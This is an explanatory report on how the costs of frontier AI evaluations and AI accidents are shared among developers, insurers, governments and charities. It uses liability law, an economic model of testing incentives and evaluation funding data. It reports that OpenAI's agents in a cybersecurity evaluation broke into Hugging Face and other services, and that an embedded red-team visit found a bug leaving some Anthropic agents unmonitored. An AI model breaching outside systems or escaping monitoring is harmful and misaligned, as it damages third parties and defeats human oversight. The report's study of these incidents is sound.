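# Sharing the costs of AI evaluations and AI accidents between developers and outside funders

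## Who can share the costs of AI testing and AI accidents

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models, run evaluations before they release a model and often while they are training it. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, also test models or check the developer's safety claims.

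Testing costs money, and so do the accidents that testing fails to prevent. A developer whose model causes harm may have a legal duty to pay for it, known as liability. Governments, charities, insurers, rival developers, investors and customers can also cover part of either cost.

A developer pays for tests in advance and can budget for them. The costs of an accident come later, if at all, and have no natural upper limit. They fall first on whoever was harmed, and the developer pays only if a court or regulator orders it to or it agrees to a settlement.

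### What makes an evaluation expensive

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, security specialists write tasks and check that each one has a solution. Engineers connect the model to the tools it needs and build an isolated environment so that its attacks harm nobody. They then run the model on every task many times because its results vary. Skilled people may try the same tasks to provide a human comparison. Finally, someone has to read the records of the runs, since a model can fail because a tool broke or succeed through a trick the task writers did not foresee.

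Staff and computing account for much of the cost of AI evaluations. Expert time is hard to secure in fields such as virology, where few people have the knowledge and other employers also want to hire them.

Access is a further problem for outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. They argue that serious assurance also requires access to model internals, training processes and governance records, as well as interviews with staff. Developers that grant such access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Granting it takes engineers' time and secure facilities, and carries some risk that commercial secrets leak. A charity that pays an evaluator's salaries in full may therefore still not get the test it wants, because the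 developer must agree to bear its own part of the cost.

The price also depends on how much confidence the reader of the results needs. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and want philanthropists, governments and developers to pay for the research that would make them practical and affordable. Evaluations also need to be repeated, because developers keep changing their models and a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers currently pay for much of this work, and governments and charities cover some of the rest.

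### How a developer comes to owe damages

In the United States, where most frontier developers are headquartered, a person harmed by an AI model can seek compensation through several legal routes.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm for which courts award damages. Judges work out what reasonable care requires case by case, and Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful companies have to be when they develop AI tools. Evaluations can be evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. A developer will look careless if it skipped a test that all its rivals run, and may look worse if it ran the test, got a bad result and released the model anyway.

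Strict liability requires the developer to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting with explosives is the classic example. It helps claimants because they don't have to prove what went on inside a secretive company. But a judge would first have to accept that training or testing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. The argument for this is that the harm could be grave and that care may not remove the risk. The argument against it is that courts have tended to reserve the rule for uncommon activities, and millions of people now use AI models every day. A court might treat the testing of a dangerous unreleased model differently from the everyday use of a chatbot.

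Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a product pay for injuries caused by a defect in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Defective design is the natural claim to bring against an AI model, and it is one of four claims that a plaintiff from Hawaii sets out in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost. It is still disputed whether software used over the internet is a product or a service, and these rules do not apply to services. Product liability also fits poorly when a developer's model causes harm before anyone has bought it.

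Claimants respond to the uncertainty by pleading several legal theories together. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 on grounds including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Lawyers often plead in the alternative, so the list alone is weak evidence of this uncertainty, but there is not yet a settled body of AI cases that would let them choose one theory.

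It is also unclear who should be the defendant, because both the developer and the business or person who gives a model instructions shape its behaviour. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. According to Moody's Analytics, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, AI companies may also get less protection from Section 230, the federal provision that largely shielded web portals and social media companies from liability for content on their platforms,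 because AI companies materially contribute to the content.

An insurer or government that promises to pay a developer's damages has to guess how often courts will award them, and against whom. Yet according to Eastland, senior figures in the Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules.

### The bills from the Hugging Face break-in

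In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several parties bore the costs of this accident.

OpenAI paid for its own investigation, which had used 3 million hours of processor time by early August. Drawing on three infrastructure experts, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, values this time at between $4 million and $15 million, most likely about $7 million. Forlini adds that OpenAI may have moved this computing from its research budget. If so, the investigation delayed research and may have required little extra spending. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and brought in new security rules, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Such a pause mainly loses a company time against its rivals,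 which is hard to state in dollars.

Hugging Face paid for its own clean-up. It analysed the attack on its own systems, using an openly available model to review more than 17,000 actions, according to Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The company reported that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, so most of its cost was presumably staff time and computing. OpenAI also found that its agents had breached four other services, which will have had costs of their own.

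Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to compensate his company for the AI attack on it with $100 million worth of computing power, rather than cash, which Hugging Face's community would use to build cyber defences. He did not sue. OpenAI had agreed to nothing by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026). In early August Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good talks". He also said that a firm of about 200 people had neither the means nor the desire for a long lawsuit against the largest AI developers, according to a Russian-language account of the interview, iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). No report of a payment, in money or in computing power, seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026.

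The Next Web argues that the strength of Delangue's demand depends on what caused the incident. If the agents' conduct revealed a new kind of hazard, the whole field needs new defences, and a large contribution from OpenAI makes sense. If OpenAI staff simply set up the test badly, the article concludes, the company owes an apology but not a fund. This is too generous to OpenAI, because carelessness is the ordinary ground for damages in negligence. A badly set up test would weaken the case for a $100 million fund but strengthen Hugging Face's claim to recover its actual losses.

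Others have gone to court, though none on Hugging Face's behalf. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in September. It told the court that it had diverted staff and money to deal with the hack, but it is seeking an order against further break-ins rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

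State governments have spent public money too. Several attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, formed a coalition to question OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California sued. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the conduct he calls unlawful, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Such civil penalties go to public funds, so even a complete victory for the state might not repay Hugging Face. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified,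 and no court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta's office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its announcement of the suit, that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. So far, public accounts show each party bearing its own costs and taxpayers funding the official response. They mention no payment by an insurer or a charity.

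### Who might pay, and in what form

Possible funders have different motives. Governments protect the public and may also want their domestic AI industry to survive a disaster. Charities may want safer models. Insurers earn money by taking on risk, and testing can help them price it. The Hindustan Times article describes insurers pricing AI policies from simulated tests of how often a model goes wrong, which amounts to an informal audit. Rival developers have an interest in one another's conduct because a disaster at one company could bring lawsuits, regulation and public distrust on them all. Investors may pay for checks before buying shares because damages would reduce the shares' value. Customers contribute through the prices they pay, and business customers can also agree by contract to take some responsibility for what a model does when they use it.

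These payers can help in nine main ways. The examples below are invented.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A funder gives money for testing and expects no repayment | A foundation pays a university team to write tests of hacking ability |
| Free testing | An outside body tests a model at its own expense | A government institute examines a new model and sends no invoice |
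| Levy | A government collects a charge from a whole industry for a common purpose | Every frontier developer pays a yearly fee into a fund for evaluators |
| Insurance | An insurer accepts a fee, the premium, and pays specified losses | An insurer pays when a developer's agent deletes a client's records |
| Pool | Several firms agree to pay for one another's losses | Five developers each contribute $100 million after an accident at one of them |
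| Indemnity | One party promises to pay another's liabilities | A health ministry promises to pay patients' claims against the developer whose model it uses |
| Liability cap | A statute or contract limits what the developer owes | A legislature limits damages to $1 billion per accident |
| Safe harbour | A legislature protects those who meet stated conditions from some lawsuits | A developer that passes an approved test can no longer face certain negligence claims |
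| Expected rescue | Nobody promises help, but the developer counts on it | Banks lend cheaply to a developer because they assume that the government would save it |

Some insurance terms also apply to other cost-sharing arrangements. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured party pays itself. Losses above the retention are divided into layers, each covering losses from one amount to a higher one and each with its own payer. A risk-based premium rises with the insured party's own risk, so a developer with poor safeguards pays more. Members of a pool may instead pay a retrospective premium, which the pool collects only after a loss. Insurers and pools both worry about correlated losses, where a single cause, such as a fault in one widely used model, produces many claims at once. The cover now on sale to AI companies is small compared with their possible liabilities, and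 some in the industry have asked the US government for a backstop, meaning a promise to pay losses above what private insurance will cover.

### Sharing a loss and shifting it

With grants, insurance, pools and indemnities, the payer has agreed to cover the costs. A liability cap reduces what the developer owes and leaves the rest of the loss with the victim, who has not agreed to bear it.

Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage, for which the developer is liable. The developer pays the first $200 million (its retention), and its insurer pays the next $300 million. If the government has promised to cover damage above $500 million, taxpayers pay the remaining $2.5 billion and the victims recover everything. If the legislature has instead capped liability at $500 million, the victims bear that $2.5 billion themselves. Apart from its premiums, the developer pays $200 million in both cases.

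Accident costs can shift to victims without any statute. Without the backstop and the cap, the developer owes $2.7 billion beyond what its insurer pays. If it has assets of only $1 billion, it is judgment-proof (unable to pay) for the rest, and the victims go without $1.7 billion.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. A safe harbour shifts losses to victims whose claims would otherwise have succeeded, though they may gain if its conditions lead to better testing and fewer accidents. If a liability cap comes with a compensation fund, the fund shares part of the losses that the cap would have shifted to victims. A levy on developers spreads costs within the industry, and brings in outside money only to the extent that customers pay higher prices or investors accept lower returns. An expected government rescue is the least definite arrangement, because the government decides afterwards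 whom to help. It might save the company and its lenders while people harmed by the model are still waiting for compensation.

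## How sharing a cost changes what a developer does

Before releasing an AI model, a developer has to decide how much testing to do. More testing costs money now but makes an expensive incident less likely later. Economists who study accident law have a standard model of this kind of choice. The version here follows *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which applies the model to anyone whose activity might injure other people.

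Let x be the amount the developer spends on testing, D the damage that an incident would do, and p(x) the chance of an incident. The chance falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Expected damage is the chance of an incident multiplied by its size, p(x)D. A developer that has to pay for all the damage it causes will choose x to minimise

x + p(x)D

The developer adds tests until one more dollar of testing would reduce expected damage by only a dollar. (In symbols, −p′(x)D = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of an incident per extra dollar of testing and D is the damage an incident causes.) This is also the best amount of testing for society, because the developer counts both the cost of the tests and the full harm to everyone else.

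Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $20 million or $60 million on tests, and the chance of an incident that causes $10 billion in damage is then 5, 2 or 1 per cent. The spending levels and probabilities are invented, but $10 billion is roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost worldwide, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. With no tests, the developer expects to pay $500 million in damages. With $20 million of tests, it expects to pay $200 million in damages, for a total of $220 million. With $60 million of tests, it expects to pay $100 million in damages, for a total of $160 million, so it spends the $60 million.

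These totals form the first row of the table. The other rows change who pays, or how much the developer is able to pay.

| Arrangement | Cost with no tests ($m) | Cost with $20m of tests ($m) | Cost with $60m of tests ($m) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for everything | 500 | 220 | 160 | $60m of tests |
| Funder pays 80% of damages, free of charge | 100 | 60 | 80 | $20m of tests |
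| Funder pays 80% of damages and 60% of testing | 100 | 48 | 44 | $60m of tests |
| No funder, but developer has only $1bn in assets | 50 | 40 | 70 | $20m of tests |
| Funder pays 80% of damages for a flat premium of $160m | 260 | 220 | 240 | $20m of tests |
| Funder pays 80% of damages for a premium equal to its expected loss | 500 | 220 | 160 | $60m of tests |

According to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, the first arrangement is appealing because liability grows automatically with the risk, and the company, which often knows best which precautions are worth their cost, chooses among them. A regulator who writes rules has to identify the right precautions early, while the field is still working them out.

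### When someone else pays part of the damages

Suppose a funder promises, free of charge, to pay 80 per cent of any damages. An incident would still do $10 billion of damage, but the developer would pay only $2 billion. The last $40 million of tests lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point, which now saves the developer an expected $20 million. The developer therefore skips those tests and spends only $20 million on testing, which makes an incident twice as likely. Its expected cost falls from $160 million to $60 million, while the total cost to everyone rises from $160 million to $220 million. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the harm.

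If the funder pays a share s of the damages, the developer chooses its testing budget x to minimise x + p(x)(1 − s)D, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and D is the damage it would cause. It stops testing once another dollar would reduce expected damage by less than 1/(1 − s) dollars. If the funder pays 80 per cent, the developer skips any test expected to prevent less than $5 of damage per dollar spent.

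A funder can cover part of the damages without changing how much the developer tests. In the example, the funder could pay just under 60 per cent and the developer would still run all the tests. The last tests cost $40 million and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so they are worth running as long as the developer bears more than $4 billion of the loss. If it bears between about $670 million and $4 billion, it chooses the middle level of testing, and if it bears less than that, it does no testing.

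A retention of a little over $4 billion would also keep the developer at the highest level. Retentions work less well when incidents vary in size. Suppose some extra tests would reduce the damage from an incident from $40 billion to $10 billion without preventing it. A developer with a $4 billion retention pays $4 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to run the tests.

A company can expect the government to share its costs even without an explicit promise. A company that sees an 80 per cent chance that the government would pay the whole bill has the same expected costs as one with a written promise that it would pay 80 per cent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this "charity hazard" among the reasons companies take too little care even without insurance.

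However, an accident costs a developer more than damages. Customers may leave, and engineers stop their usual work to investigate, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face break-in. No funder in the example pays for those losses. If they came to more than $2 billion, the developer would go back to spending $60 million on tests despite the 80 per cent cover.

Free cover for damages is likely to weaken a developer's care most where accidents would hurt outsiders. Trout's review of the economic literature suggests that when the victims are customers, as when a coding agent introduces a fault into a client's systems, market pressure gives developers much of the incentive to take care that liability would. It gives them much less when the victims are bystanders, as when a model escapes during testing and attacks other companies' computers.

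### When the developer cannot pay

A developer whose assets A are less than D cannot lose more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)A. It would do the same if a funder had promised, free of charge, to pay everything above A, but here the victims bear the excess. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem and showed that, under strict liability, an injurer with more assets takes more care, and one with few enough assets takes none. In the example, a developer with $1 billion runs only the $20 million of tests, and one with $500 million runs none.

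Shavell also separated how carefully a company acts from whether it should act at all. Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $100 million before testing and damages, and nobody else gains from it. Even with the best testing, the release costs society $160 million, so the developer should not release the model. But the developer with $1 billion expects to pay only $40 million, so it goes ahead.

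Shavell found the problem less severe where the developer is liable only for negligence. Suppose a developer has $3 billion in assets and courts treat the full set of tests, which costs $60 million, as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would stop at $20 million of tests, because its expected cost, including liability, would be $80 million, against $90 million for the full set. Under negligence, it would owe nothing after an accident if it had run the full set, so its total cost would be $60 million. Stopping at $20 million of tests would still have an expected cost of $80 million, so it would run them all. But this requires courts to say how much testing reasonable care involves, and few precedents yet do so for AI.

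There is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects real companies. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to hold insurance for damage beyond their own assets. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape large claims, the rule should have changed their behaviour more than that of large firms. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that it did. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, according to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the research. Safer practice explains only part of the fall, because many small drillers also cut production and those with the worst records left the market.

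Whether frontier developers are in this position depends on the size of the loss. Trout's 2025 article considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that he thinks private insurers could cover for one company. He judged it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. Smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt, and OpenAI's fate would depend on whether investors put in more money after the disaster. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when he wrote, and in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company of that size can more easily raise $20 billion, but the accident that created the liability could also drive investors away.

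### When someone else pays for tests

When a funder pays a share t of the testing bill, the developer minimises (1 − t)x + p(x)D, so each test costs it less. A developer that already bears all the damages could then test beyond the point where more tests are worth their full price. In the example, no higher level of testing exists, so a 60 per cent subsidy would give $36 million to a developer that was going to spend $60 million anyway.

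The subsidy is more useful when someone else is already paying for part of the damages. With both kinds of help, the developer minimises (1 − t)x + (1 − s)p(x)D. If the two shares, t and s, are equal, both terms shrink in the same proportion and the developer makes the same choice as under full liability. The shares don't have to match exactly here because there are only three levels of testing. A subsidy covering more than half of the testing bill makes the highest level the cheapest for the developer again, and the table shows the result at 60 per cent.

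The subsidy also cuts the funder's expected spending from $160 million to $116 million. Without it, the whole amount is damages. With it, the funder pays $36 million towards tests and expects to pay $80 million in damages. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research for the same reason, as American car insurers did when they funded crashworthiness ratings.

Some tests may deserve a subsidy even if a developer pays all its own damages. Trout (2026) notes that a company bears the full cost of its safety research while rivals get much of the benefit. For example, a new way to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be useful to every laboratory, so no single laboratory has reason to pay what it is worth to all of them.

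### When the payer charges for cover

An insurer can undo the effect of its cover by setting the premium equal to its expected payment at each level of testing. In the example, that payment is $400 million if the developer does no tests, $160 million after $20 million of tests and $80 million after the full set. With these premiums, the developer's total cost at each level is the same as without cover, so it chooses $60 million of tests.

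A flat premium does not have this effect. If the insurer charges $160 million whatever the developer does, every figure in the second row of the table rises by $160 million and the middle level remains the cheapest. The premium may still affect whether the developer releases the model. Free cover brings the expected cost of a release down to $60 million. The flat premium brings it back up to $220 million, so the developer would not release a model worth $100 million. Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, similarly argues in his 2026 article that even crude premiums, based on a company's size or how widely it deploys its models, would discourage excessive activity.

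Petrol stations offer a real-world comparison of flat and risk-based prices. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, and Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that covered owners at a price unrelated to their risk. The Michigan and Illinois funds had become insolvent by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and its tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged owners less if they had safer equipment.

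Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states. After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to its neighbours. They estimated that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. The comparison is fairly convincing because any owner preferred the subsidised fund where one existed, so the result does not come from careful owners choosing private cover.

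AI testing is only partly comparable to fuel tanks. An insurer can find out whether a tank is bare steel or fibreglass, and leaks happen often enough to show which tanks are risky. It is much harder for an insurer to tell how thoroughly a developer searched for dangerous behaviour, or whether its staff took a worrying result seriously. Shavell made the general point that insurers can reward safety equipment that they can verify cheaply, but often cannot reward good conduct. Evidence on how closely insurers monitor their customers is mixed.

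Whether an insurer can observe a developer's care matters especially if a government makes insurance compulsory. Judgment-proof companies, whose assets are too small to cover the harm they could cause, have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a developer with $1 billion in assets insures itself against a $10 billion loss, nine-tenths of the premium pays for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Making insurance compulsory solves this, but Shavell showed that full cover eliminates the motive for care if the insurer cannot observe it. In the example, the uninsured developer with $1 billion runs $20 million of tests. Full compulsory cover at a price unrelated to its testing ensures that victims are fully compensated, but the developer then runs no tests and the chance of an incident rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

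*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets instead. This keeps their own money at risk without anyone having to observe how careful they are. However, it also excludes some companies whose work is worth doing. In the example, a $4 billion minimum would lead to full testing, but it would exclude most small developers, including those whose models could never do $10 billion of damage.

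A well-informed insurer could improve on full liability, since a developer may misjudge its own risk. Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the most successful AI developers are probably those that most underestimate the dangers. A developer that believes its risk is a fifth of the true figure expects costs of $100 million, $60 million and $80 million at the three levels, the same as with free 80 per cent cover, so it makes the same choice. A premium based on the true risk would correct the mistake if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's.

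### When subsidies replace tests or speed up releases

A subsidy can replace money that the developer would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. In the earlier example, the developer with free 80 per cent cover spends $20 million on tests. If a public institute runs those same tests at no charge, the developer can rely on the institute's results and spend nothing. It has no financial reason to go on to the highest level of testing, which would cost it another $40 million and save it only $20 million in expected damages. The institute has then spent $20 million, and the chance of an incident is still 2 per cent.

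A funder could get the same tests done for less than a 60 per cent subsidy by paying only for testing that goes beyond what the developer would do alone. A grant of $25 million, available only to a developer that completes the full $60 million of tests, would lower its expected cost at that level to $55 million, below the $60 million it expects to pay at the middle level. But the funder has to know what the developer would have done otherwise and be able to tell a thorough test from a token one. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government add public money to safety research projects that developers have helped fund. The developers' contributions would show which projects they think are useful, though some of the public money might replace spending they had already planned.

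Subsidised testing also makes each release cheaper for the developer. Suppose a model would earn the developer $50 million before testing and damages. If the funder covers 80 per cent of damages but none of the testing, the developer expects to pay $60 million and doesn't release the model. If the funder also pays for 60 per cent of the testing, the developer's expected cost drops to $44 million and it releases the model, at a total expected cost to society of $160 million.

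The subsidy would raise total expected damage only if it more than doubled the number of releases, because each release carries $200 million of expected damage after the middle level of testing and $100 million after the full set. A saving of $16 million per model seems unlikely to do that when training a frontier model costs far more. If a funder supplied scarce testers and this let a company in a close race release a model weeks earlier, the company might value those weeks more than the subsidy. It might instead spend them on further tests, but competition gives it a reason not to.

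### When test results become evidence

In the model, testing only reduces the damages a developer expects to pay. In court, a bad test result can increase them, because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger. According to *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, documented warnings make a company much more likely to lose in court, which can push it towards caution. The post also reports that this legal risk often leads companies to avoid discussing dangers in email.

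In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan expects fear of liability to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious problem because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is in some respects "perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate properly.

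The example shows when this fear would change a developer's choice. Suppose that victims win all of their cases if the developer has test records, but only half if it has none. A developer that bears the whole loss then expects to pay $250 million without tests, still more than the $160 million cost of full testing. A developer with free 80 per cent cover expects to pay only $50 million without tests, against $60 million at the middle level, so it stops testing entirely. Paying for 60 per cent of its tests makes the highest level its cheapest option again, but by only $6 million. If victims won only a third of their cases without records, that subsidy would not be enough.

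These numbers overstate the danger in one respect, because courts may also treat a skipped test as carelessness. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would further weaken the perverse incentive to skip tests. Trout favours it for catastrophic harms, partly because insurers would then put their effort into reducing harm rather than fighting over blame. He reports that in some cyberattack cases, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

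The same worry may limit testing by outsiders. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that few AI companies let independent researchers test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. Flaws can damage a company's reputation and its position in court, and paying the researchers' costs would not remove either concern.

### When nobody could pay

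Large companies and governments can cover a loss of $10 billion, but some possible losses from AI are beyond their means. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and some researchers think that advanced AI could threaten human survival. In that last case, a government would be as judgment-proof as a start-up, so a promise to pay afterwards would neither compensate anybody nor give the developer a reason to be careful.

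Payments made before an accident do not have this limit. A funder can subsidise tests for a danger of any size, and a government can charge a developer in advance according to how dangerous its next model is likely to be. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes such a charge for each large training run and compares it to a tax on the expected harm. Like a risk-based premium, the charge would reward testing only if it fell when the developer made its model safer. It would be hard to set because governments have no record of past disasters to check their estimates against.

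## Who pays for evaluations today

Frontier developers run and pay for most evaluations of their own models. The clearest evidence is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It matches every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the public documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so.

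A small set of charities, companies and governments provides most of the money for outside testing. Some developers fund evaluators that help test their own models. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, so adding up the evaluators listed in each card overstates how many organisations do this work.

Some bunching of this kind would happen by luck even if every evaluation drew its funders at random, but the real funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the comparison does not identify the cause. Perhaps few charities are interested in the subject, or perhaps they all back the evaluators with the best record. In either case, if one funder changed its priorities, several developers could lose an outside tester at the same time.

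The study counts each evaluation equally, whatever it cost. A short set of multiple-choice questions counts as much as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards, so outsiders' share of the spending may be far from 32 per cent. The study also relies on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. It would leave out any payment a developer made to an evaluator under a confidential contract, so the true share of company money could be higher than the map shows.

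### What an evaluation costs

Evaluators seldom publish the price of a complete evaluation. The nearest substitute is the money that funders set aside for particular tests. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' charitable giving, describes a grant to Apart Research for testing whether AI models manipulate people. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations to the non-profit, which studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). One of these is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

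| Work | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research runs manipulation tests for the EU AI Office for six months | Founders Pledge | $200,000 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI pilots a new benchmark | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 |
| Epoch AI improves FrontierMath | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | March 2025 |
| Epoch AI pays for computing | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | July 2026 |

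The grant to Apart Research comes to about $33,000 a month for a whole team. That is cheap if the grant covers all of the team's costs, but it may not, since an evaluator can draw on several grants for the same work.

Sending people into a developer's offices can also be cheap for the evaluator. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the visit uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day. Assuming an evaluator costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the three weeks cost METR about $23,000.

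On METR's next visit, in July and August, it and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, after planning for two. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A larger grant to METR would have helped only with the shortage of staff, because OpenAI controlled the access.

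Repeating tests is expensive because of the computing it requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, notes that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing. Assessors more commonly repeat only the tests whose results are surprising or fall close to a threshold at which the developer would have to add safeguards.

These sums are all far below the invented $20 million and $60 million in the earlier example, but each covers only a narrow task done by an outsider. Since developers rarely publish their internal testing budgets, it is hard to say how large a subsidy would need to be to change their behaviour.

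### Governments that test without charge

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models without charging developers. The government set up the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, has had much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget.

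Taxpayers do not cover the whole cost of a free government test. Public staff at the two institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation, they used benchmarks it had funded through an open call for proposals, as well as tasks written by METR. The developers supplied the models, which they could have withheld because pre-release testing is voluntary.

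The American institute has also tried to share the work with Scale AI, a private company that sells data and testing to AI developers. Under their agreement, the two write new tests together and Scale runs them. A developer of any size can have its model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world, which saves each country from repeating the work. Scale also argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure at great expense. Its announcement doesn't include a price or make clear whether the tested company, the government or Scale pays for a run.

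Governments also pay private evaluators. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Epoch lists consultations for the AI Office and the British government's technology department.

### Charitable grants

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says it shared the award with RAND, a research institute. METR would develop tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents and help companies and governments run those tests, while RAND concentrated on misuse. Published summaries of the award put METR's share at about $17 million out of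 $38 million. METR has since gained many other supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm.

Epoch depends much more on one donor. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is roughly 96 per cent of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. That share overstates how far Epoch's testing depends on the foundation, because it leaves out gifts below $70,000 and Epoch's paid work, and because much of the money supports research on other subjects, such as data centres. Even so, replacing Coefficient Giving would take dozens of donors the size of the others.

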